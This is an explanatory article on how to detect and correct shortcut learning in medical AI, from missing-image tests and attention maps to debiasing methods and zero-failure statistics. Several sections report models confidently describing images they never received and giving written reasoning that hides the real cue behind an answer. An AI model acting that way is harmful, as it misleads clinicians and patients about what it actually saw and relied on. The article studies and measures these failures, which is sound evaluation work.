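The simplest test is to ask about an image without supplying one. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions across 20 categories. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted an answer as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. They used GPT-5 to classify the answers, although it was also one of the models under test.

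GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested each produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details were specific. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

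The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Diseases were more common in its answers than normal findings and refusals combined, and they included emergencies such as a heart attack. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, which makes mirages more likely. This could also happen in a hospital if an upload fails and the software still sends a prompt stating that an image is attached. A hospital can check for this fault without access to the model's internals by sending requests with the image left out.

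Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The average ratio was 70% to 80%. This ratio overstates how much the models can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them would have a ratio of 50/70, or 71%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions.

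The results are more informative for two benchmarks with five options per question, where guessing would give about 20%. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine in general:

| Model | MicroVQA, with images | MicroVQA, without | MedXpertQA-MM, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
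| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Without images, all three models did much better than guessing. The paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Its own figures for Gemini-3-Pro do not fit this claim. On MicroVQA, for instance, adding the images improved accuracy by 36.7 percentage points, from 32.1%.

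Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research had found a similar pattern about six months earlier in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using quiz questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would get 20% right.

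To test how a model uses an image it receives, which removing the image cannot show, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers interpret as reliance on learned associations between images and answers. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them, its answers would have stayed roughly the same, and at most about 17% of them could have been correct after the swap.

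### Faults of the benchmark and faults of the model

When a model answers a question correctly without the image, the flaw may be in the benchmark rather than the model. If a question describes a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, a doctor could also guess lung cancer without seeing the scan, so the question is a poor test of reading images.

Asadi and colleagues showed how large this fault can be. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest radiographs. On new test questions, it beat the leading image-and-text models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favoured the small model because it was trained on questions from the same source. But it could only have succeeded if the wording of the questions and options contained strong clues to the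 answers.

Some models may also have seen benchmark questions during training, since the questions are public. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark in particular.

A model that describes an image it never received has failed, even if its answer is correct. It should ask for the image, but ordinary scoring penalises this. In Gu and colleagues' test of 175 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer.

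A benchmark can reward such caution. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 radiology cases in which models rate their confidence and may answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident errors lose as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The 16 models tested included newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The best model scored 758 out of 2,000, compared with 988.7 for radiologists. Models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case. These results suggest that newer models still often answer when they should say "I don't know", although the benchmark does not repeat the missing-image test.

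Asadi and colleagues tried to repair existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks remained. This method also deletes good questions, because a model can guess the right answer. If three models guessed independently at random on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), so even a benchmark in which every question required the image would lose about half.

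On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is worse than guessing. One reason may be that the cleaning kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly from the text alone. Whenever the image did not change its answer, it was wrong again. The researchers therefore advise using the shortened benchmarks only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

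### Changing the answer options

The options in a multiple-choice question can act as spurious cues. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options in each of the 175 questions with options from unrelated questions. When GPT-5 answered without the images, this change lowered its accuracy from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate for guessing. Its above-chance accuracy must therefore have depended on the original set of options, for instance on which diagnoses tend to appear together in exam questions. When GPT-5 had the images, the change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

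Shuffling the answer options had less effect. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 32.0% without images, with ten fewer correct answers, and rose to 70.9% with images. Changes of this size could be partly random.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option instead. They took 100 text-only questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and put "None of the other answers" in place of the right answer. In one question, for example, the right answer had been "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers compared six models on both versions of these:

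| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 questions |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 questions |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, had net losses of 18, 23 and 25 questions, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which loss.

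The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions on which a model's result changed. If the new option made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. If DeepSeek-R1 lost six questions and gained none, the probability of all six changes going the same way by chance would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03. That makes even the smallest drop in the study hard to dismiss as noise, though its size is uncertain with a sample of 68 questions.

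Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argue that, because the clinical problem is the same, a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions. In the original version, a model only has to pick the best option, but in the altered version it has to be confident enough to reject every option offered. This is harder for people too, and the study did not test how much doctors' scores would fall. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering. The team ran its tests in March and April 2025, so newer models may do better.

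### Changing details without clinical meaning

Patients' messages contain typing errors, anxious phrases and other details that should not affect a model's advice. A tester can check whether they do by misspelling a few words in a message such as "I have had chest tightness since yesterday", or adding "I'm so scared", and comparing the replies. The tester can also change the patient's gender, but only when clinicians agree that it is irrelevant to the decision. Gender could matter a great deal for abdominal pain, because the patient might be pregnant.

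The tester should count the changes in each direction as well as measure overall accuracy. Suppose an edit makes a model tell eight patients who should go to hospital to stay at home, and corrects eight errors elsewhere. Accuracy is unchanged, but eight more patients have received dangerous advice because of how they wrote.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with emotional and contradictory wording. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score most, from 6.53 to 3.98 on the study's own index. In five of 40 cases with contradictory statements, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three models kept theirs. Judgements of clinical urgency were more stable, and all four models changed them in only about 5% of cases.

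Emotional wording, unlike an unusual answer option, is common in real messages, so a model that gives worse advice because of it has a fault that matters in use. A doctor might reasonably reconsider after being contradicted, so the five cases are evidence of a fault only because GPT-5's first judgement was right.

Doctors also respond to irrelevant details, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines how changing such details affects both human and model decisions. Without a human comparison, a tester can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is less consistent than the clinicians it would assist.

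### Comparing attention maps with radiologists' markings

When a model's developers release its parameters, testers can also look at its *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. *PSF-Med* (2026) explains how to turn these weights into a heatmap for MedGemma, Google's medical image-and-text model. MedGemma represents an image as a 16 × 16 grid. The method averages the attention on each square over several layers of the network, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and keeps the top 10% of the area. If A is this area and B is the box a radiologist drew around the disease, the two scores are

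coverage = |A ∩ B| / |B|

precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

where |A ∩ B| is the area they share. These scores need a baseline. A random tenth of the image would cover 10% of the box on average. If the disease occupies only 2% of the image, even a map that covers it completely can't have a precision above 20%.

A more demanding baseline is an average anatomical template. To make one for an enlarged heart, researchers average radiologists' markings from many patients. The template highlights the same part of the chest for every patient, and it will often be right without using the patient's image.

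Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this baseline to audit four models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with radiologists' markings. But the Russian article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") reports that on typical cases the models' attention was no more accurate than the templates. Only the cases with disease in an unusual place showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating it from the image.

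The typical cases alone do not prove that the models ignored the image, because a template performs well when the disease is where it usually is. But another finding supports the concern that they did. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that the models located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to locate disease directly. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position in the body and poorly on those that can appear anywhere.

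The Hyderabad team also showed 124 cases to two radiologists, who preferred MedGemma's heatmaps to MAIRA-2's despite their lower overlap. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, also argues that pixel-level overlap is the wrong measure. It reports that the model attended to the relevant region in 90.2% of chest radiographs, and that the heatmap moved when the question changed from pneumothorax to rib fractures. But the heatmap would also move if the model used a fixed template for each condition, so this result does not show that the heatmap depends on the patient's image.

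Covering parts of an image can test whether a model relies on the areas it attends to. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with chest radiographs and checked whether the areas with the most attention were those that changed the answer. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the positive correlation it showed between attention and effect was between two signals close to zero.

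The attention maps also overlapped radiologists' markings no more than they overlapped the same markings moved elsewhere or placed at random. No method put more than 22% of its weight inside the marked region. Two ordinary chest-radiograph classifiers passed the same tests, so the tests were probably not too hard.

Shortcuts are especially hard to find when the cue is a small object. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which the heatmap for a small foreign body or piece of metal spread over much of the chest. A heatmap that coarse would be little help in identifying a hospital tag or a chest drain as the cue. Some of the spread can come from the explanation method instead of the model. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) notes that the smoothing applied to every map moved attention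 from small structures to their surroundings.

### Does written reasoning disclose the cue?

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, a 2024 paper, found that GPT-4 could imitate clinicians' reasoning without becoming less accurate. It argued that doctors could use this reasoning to judge whether an answer was likely to be correct. Doctors can check the stated facts and logic, but the model may have reached its answer in another way, in which case the explanation would not reveal a shortcut.

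In the missing-image tests, Asadi and colleagues found that models often did not mention the textual clues that could have led them to an answer, and instead described an image that would justify the answer. The small language model trained on ReXVQA cannot process images, yet its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

Gu and colleagues found similar problems when they manually reviewed models' explanations. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, the model misread the image at the start, and its later reasoning steps reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

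These examples show that written reasoning can omit the real basis of an answer, but not how often it does. To measure that, a tester could add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and find the cases where it changes the answer. If the remark changed 20 answers and the model's reasoning mentioned it in five of them, the disclosure rate would be 25%. A mention of an improper cue is a good reason to test directly whether the model relies on it, though the model may also rely on cues that its reasoning doesn't mention.

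## Can a shortcut be removed once it is found?

Once developers have confirmed a shortcut, they can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. In an additive model, they can edit the faulty curve directly. An image network has no such curve, and correction methods usually require developers to label which images contain the cue.

Many methods need this information as a *group label*, which combines an image's diagnosis with the presence or absence of the cue. The two-hospital example has four groups: 400 patients with pneumonia and 600 without at hospital A, and 50 with pneumonia and 950 without at hospital B. The group of 50 is the hardest to protect, because the tag points to the wrong diagnosis and there are so few examples to learn from.

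### Changing the data

The most thorough remedy is to collect new data in which the cue does not predict the disease, as in DeGrave's third COVID-19 dataset. But this is expensive, and some cues are hard to avoid. To get pneumothorax images without chest drains, for example, developers would have to search for patients whom doctors had not yet treated.

Cropping takes less work if the cue lies away from the anatomy. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a pneumonia pipeline by Ahmed and colleagues (2022) that normalised the radiographs and cropped them to the relevant region. This made the model less dependent on spurious cues, but its designers had to know which cues were likely. Cropping did not help DeGrave's team, whose images contained too many other shortcuts. Another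 common technique covers random parts of each training image, but this can hide a small sign of disease.

Developers can also balance the groups. In the two-hospital example, they could keep 50 images from each group, but that would leave only 200 of the 2,000. Or they could repeat images until every group has 950, using each image in the 50-image groups 19 times. Either way, the tag no longer predicts pneumonia, but the copies add no new patients. If ten of the 50 pneumonia images in a small group show a pacemaker, the enlarged group contains 190 that do, and the model may learn to associate pacemakers with pneumonia.

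### Changing the training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) instead looks for the parameters θ that minimise the loss in whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The sum covers the n_g images in group g. Suppose the loss on an image is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The tag-reading model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.05 at hospital B, so its average loss is 3.0 on the 50 pneumonia patients there but 0.44 over all 2,000 patients. A model that reads only the tag has to give every patient at B the same probability of pneumonia, so the loss in its worst group is at least 0.69, the value for a probability of 0.5. A model has to use something else in the image to do better.

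A large network can also do better in training by memorising the 50 rare images, which doesn't improve its predictions for new patients. Group DRO therefore works best with strong penalties on large parameters and early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training and validation image.

Another approach penalises the network for using a forbidden region. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), developers mark the cue with a mask m, which is 1 on the tag and 0 elsewhere, and training minimises

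L + λ Σₚ (mₚ × ∂ log f(x)/∂xₚ)²

where p runs over the pixels, f(x) is the predicted probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if small changes to the tag would alter the prediction. RRR needs a mask for each affected image, and it cannot deal with a cue that covers the whole image, such as brightness. It may also leave a loophole, because a network can rely on the tag even where the gradient is 0, as in the earlier example of the tag's brightness.

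*Right Reason ClArC* applies the same idea inside the network. ClArC, short for Class Artifact Compensation, is a family of methods that represent the cue by a concept activation vector v. The penalty is

(∇ₐF · v)²

where F is the network's score and a is the embedding at the chosen layer. The method needs only a yes-or-no label for the cue on a representative set of images, and it can handle brightness or colour. It works only as well as v represents the cue.

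### Changing the finished network

*Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the last layer, which turns the embedding into a diagnosis. It assumes that the network has learned the real signs of disease but gives the cue too much weight. In the earlier example, the disease score was 3h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ measured lung opacity and h₂ recorded the patient's sex. Retraining on balanced groups could bring the weight on h₂ close to 0, but new weights would not help if the network had never learned to measure lung opacity.

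This method needs group labels for a fairly small, balanced set of images, preferably ones the network was not trained on. All groups must be the same size, so the smallest group limits the size of the set.

*Projective ClArC* leaves the weights alone and removes the cue from each embedding as the image passes through the network:

a′ = a − (v · a − c)v

Here v has length 1, and c is the average of v · a for images without the cue. Suppose v is the earlier vector (0.8, 0.6), now standing for rulers in skin photographs, and c = 2.0. The image with the embedding (5, 1) scored 4.6, so the method subtracts (4.6 − 2.0)v = 2.6v. The new embedding is (2.92, −0.56), which scores 2.0, the average for images without a ruler.

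If the first number in the embedding also measures how irregular the lesion's border is, the edit has reduced that measurement from 5 to 2.92. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". A *reactive* version limits the damage by editing only images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the cue. Both versions need cue labels to calculate v, but they can work without retraining.

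### Adding generated images

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) adds generated images to the rare groups. Suppose most healthy tissue in the training data is pink and most cancerous tissue is purple, because the two came from different laboratories. A generator edits a pink, healthy image until the network classifies it as cancer. If only the colour has changed, an expert will say the tissue is still healthy, and the image joins the training data as healthy purple tissue, one of the rare combinations. If the generator has instead added convincing signs of cancer, the expert agrees with the network and the method discards the image.

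CFKD works without group labels, and it can work even when a rare group has no examples. It requires a generator that produces realistic medical images and an expert to judge many of them.

### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender tested five of these methods on the images they had used to evaluate SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They made two versions of every dataset except the ovarian follicle data. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a group that made up 2% of its class had eight images for training and two for validation. In the follicle data, roughly a fifth of the images in each class went against the usual pairing of cue and class.

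Before correction, the network trained on the symmetric tissue images scored 99.0% on validation data but 55.3% on a balanced test set. Its accuracy in the worst group was 9.2%. It had classified every training image correctly, so it must have memorised the rare ones.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data when the methods that need group labels had the true ones. "Sym." and "asym." are the two versions.

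| Images and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (sym.) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares (asym.) | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling faces, watermark (sym.) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling faces (asym.) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
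| Blond hair, gender (sym.) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond hair (asym.) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Cancerous tissue, colour cast (sym.) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancerous tissue (asym.) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Most corrections helped, but none removed the problem. Even with the best method for each medical dataset, the network still misclassified about a quarter to a third of the worst-performing group.

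Delzer and Bender rank CFKD first because it had the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups in six of the nine tests. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in four tests, none of them medical, and it lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric tissue images. The researchers could not find the cause of that drop, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue was realistic.

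The comparison also favoured CFKD because a second network, trained on balanced data, stood in for the human expert and gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because the researchers had no spare images and reused training images. In most cases, the network already classified these perfectly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method did well on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

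### Labels from SpRAy instead of true labels

Hospitals rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy. They could obtain usable ones for only five of the nine datasets. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's:

| Images | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
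| Squares (sym.) | 4.8%, 5.0% | 50.3%, 49.0% | 37.3%, 39.7% | 53.6%, 75.2% |
| Squares (asym.) | 50.0%, 45.2% | 58.8%, 56.0% | 63.0%, 32.2% | 81.0%, 73.8% |
| Smiling faces (sym.) | 34.1%, 18.8% | 4.8%, 40.8% | 27.6%, 34.6% | 32.6%, 12.6% |
| Cancerous tissue (asym.) | 60.5%, 57.5% | 75.6%, 38.6% | 65.3%, 32.2% | 54.9%, 34.7% |
| Ovarian follicles | 70.8%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 59.3% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 45.8% |

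On the tissue images, three of the four methods scored lower with SpRAy's labels than the uncorrected network, which scored 42.1%. A team that relied on these automatic labels could therefore have harmed patients.

Wrong labels do not explain all the differences. SpRAy's labels for the squares were almost perfect, yet Projective ClArC fell from 63.0% to 32.2% on one version and Right Reason ClArC rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on the other. The researchers attribute much of this instability to how they had to choose between models.

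### Why two validation images are not enough

Each method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer where it acts. Developers try many combinations and keep the model that does best on validation data. If a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image in that group changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

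Suppose developers try 100 versions of a correction, each of which would correctly classify 30% of new patients in the rare group. If the validation set has only two images from that group, each version has a 9% chance (0.3²) of classifying both correctly. About nine versions will therefore appear perfect on the rare group, even though they are no better than the rest.

Validation scores were also an unreliable guide to choosing settings in the experiments. On the asymmetric hair photographs, Projective ClArC worked best on test data when applied at layer 6 of the network, but it scored best on the validation images at layer 1. For the follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing a version of Right Reason ClArC by its validation score was little better than choosing at random. Group DRO has fewer settings to tune, which probably made its results more consistent.

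A team with few cases where the shortcut fails must therefore divide them between training the correction and finding out which version of it works. Trying fewer versions reduces the risk of choosing one that did well only by chance. Collecting more of these cases would help with both training and selection.

### Corrections on larger medical datasets

Pahde and colleagues obtained better results with more data and accurate labels. They corrected networks that had learned the cues planted in their medical datasets, and tested them on ordinary images and on images with the cue added to every class. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network before correction and after reactive Projective ClArC:

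| Dataset and cue | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Cue added, before | Cue added, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 87% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 97% | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Chest radiographs, brightness | 81% | 81% | 42% | 76% |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy on the endoscopy images and radiographs without measurably reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. On skin-lesion images, the black circle still reduced accuracy by 27 points after the correction. The researchers knew where they had planted each cue, so a hospital with incomplete labels should expect a smaller improvement.

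Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that separate information about the disease from information about the cue. One approach splits the embedding into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue, and minimises

L + λD(z₁, z₂)

where L averages the losses for predicting the disease and the cue, and D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The choice of D matters. *Distance correlation* is 0 only if the parts are independent. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, as the researchers used it, compares the distributions of the two parts, and these can match even when the parts are identical copies. A low value therefore does not guarantee separation.

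The tests used handwritten digits, retinal scans and 100,014 chest radiographs. On the radiographs, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue. The methods improved classification when the cue had been strongly correlated with the label during training. The best models combined these methods with balanced sampling, and they outperformed balancing alone with a similar amount of computation. The models' embeddings also differed between methods in ways that classification scores did not show. The methods need labels for the cue as well as the disease.

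Boland and colleagues reduced the labelling work by training two networks. They fine-tuned a "teacher" on a small set of images, selected by hand to be free of the shortcut, and trained a "student" on the large, flawed dataset. They attached small classifiers to several layers of each network to make predictions from its internal state. Training penalised the student when its predictions differed from the teacher's, both at those layers and at the output. For example, if the student predicted a pneumothorax with high confidence after detecting a drain, the penalty would push its prediction towards that of a teacher that ignored drains.

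The researchers tested this on chest radiographs, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans. In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained entirely on data without the shortcut, even on images from other sources. Matching the intermediate layers worked better than matching only the output. The student's large training set needs no group labels, but someone still has to know enough about the shortcut to choose images without it for the teacher. If the teacher's images contain an unnoticed cue, the student may learn it too.

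### Two ways a fix can fail

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one of these cues often increased its reliance on the other. Using any cue that predicts the label still lowers the training loss, so a network prevented from using the easiest cue may learn the next easiest.

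In Delzer and Bender's tissue images, correcting the colour difference between hospitals would still leave another cue, the black bar in some of the healthy images. Their comparison measured only one cue per dataset, so a method could have scored well while the network became more dependent on something else.

A correction can also fail when the model moves to another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that made more errors for some demographic groups than others. Correcting demographic shortcuts reduced these gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

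A correction made at one hospital may not hold at another. One possible reason is that it balances errors for a particular mix of patients and equipment. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in both men and women after correction at hospital A. If hospital B's scanner makes the disease harder to see in women, the unchanged model might still miss 10% of cases in men but 18% in women.

### Rechecking the corrected model

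After a correction, the team should repeat the intervention test on images that it did not use to train the correction or choose its settings. In the two-hospital example, if the correction worked, pasting A's tag onto new images from B should have no larger effect than the control edits. The team should also test other suspected cues before and after the correction to see whether the model has come to rely more on any of them.

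Editing the image is a better test here than a concept score such as TCAV, which Pahde and colleagues also used to measure sensitivity. Right Reason ClArC directly penalises sensitivity along a concept vector, so if the test uses the same vector, a good score may show only that training reduced that sensitivity. The network could still detect the cue in a form that the vector does not capture.

The team also has to check whether the correction made the model worse at detecting pneumonia. Overall accuracy on the original test data is misleading here because the shortcut inflated it. If a model relied partly on the tag and partly on the lungs, its pooled AUROC should fall once it ignores the tag, but its AUROC within each hospital should stay the same or rise. A fall within both hospitals suggests that the model has also stopped using genuine signs of pneumonia.

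The same comparison should cover age groups, scanners and the rare group, first at the original hospital and then at the hospital that plans to use the model.

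## What does a clean debugging result prove?

Suppose the two-hospital team has corrected and rechecked its pneumonia model. Pasting hospital A's tag onto images from hospital B no longer changes any diagnosis, and the AUROC within each hospital has not dropped. To conclude that the model is safe to use, the team must assume that they tested enough patients to notice a rare failure, and that the model will behave the same way under conditions they did not test. They must also assume that they classed the right cues as spurious, and that patients do better when doctors use a model without shortcuts.

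### No failures in n patients

Call it a failure when pasting the tag changes a patient's diagnosis. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The exact formula is better for smaller samples.

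The bound is much weaker for a rare slice. The table assumes that 1% of patients belong to the slice and that no test patient produced a failure:

| Patients tested | Upper bound, all patients | Patients in the slice | Upper bound, slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Usually none | No bound |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 | 1% |

Pneumothorax without a chest drain could easily be such a slice. If 5% of radiographs show a pneumothorax and a fifth of those patients have no drain, the slice makes up 1% of the images. After a clean result on 3,000 patients, the model could still fail on one in ten of the patients who most need the diagnosis. Searching the archives for 300 untreated patients would take far less work than testing 30,000 patients at random.

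Ten radiographs from each of 300 patients provide fewer than 3,000 independent cases, possibly close to 300. The same applies to hospitals. If a team picks three hospitals at random and does not find the fault at any of them, up to 63% of all hospitals could still have it.

The bound also holds only if the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If they never check for a particular cue, they may notice none of the failures it causes, and testing more patients will not help.

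Some statisticians object to basing decisions on this bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the new data with everything already known. Suppose experience with similar models is equivalent to 100 earlier cases with an expected failure rate of 1% (a Beta(1, 99) prior, in Bayesian terms). After 30 clean cases, the expected rate would be about 0.8%, and the upper bound would be 2.3% instead of 10%.

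*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If two slices each have 30 clean cases, the upper bound on each slice's failure rate is about 10%. But if both true rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failure in either slice would be about 0.2%, far below the intended 5%.

These are good reasons not to treat 3/n as an estimate of the failure rate. But the Bayesian alternative has its own weakness in debugging, because experience with earlier models is relevant only if the new model relies on similar features. Even two models built from the same data and code may rely on different features.

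### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training a network usually starts from partly random parameters, and a different start can lead to a model that relies on different features. If a hospital tag and the opacity of the lungs predicted pneumonia equally well in the training data, a model could use either one and get the same test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score about equally well on data from the original source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

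The researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same model several times, changing only the random starting point. They then measured how much the copies' results varied on *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. Fifty copies of a standard network for classifying everyday photographs had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Their average accuracy on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

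Their first medical example was a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They tested ten copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration, the match between predicted risk and actual frequency of disease, on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

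The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the model differed more in their accuracy on some skin types than in their overall accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types, and the spread was larger than random variation would readily produce for only one of them, which had 798 cases (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about 11%. They call the finding exploratory.

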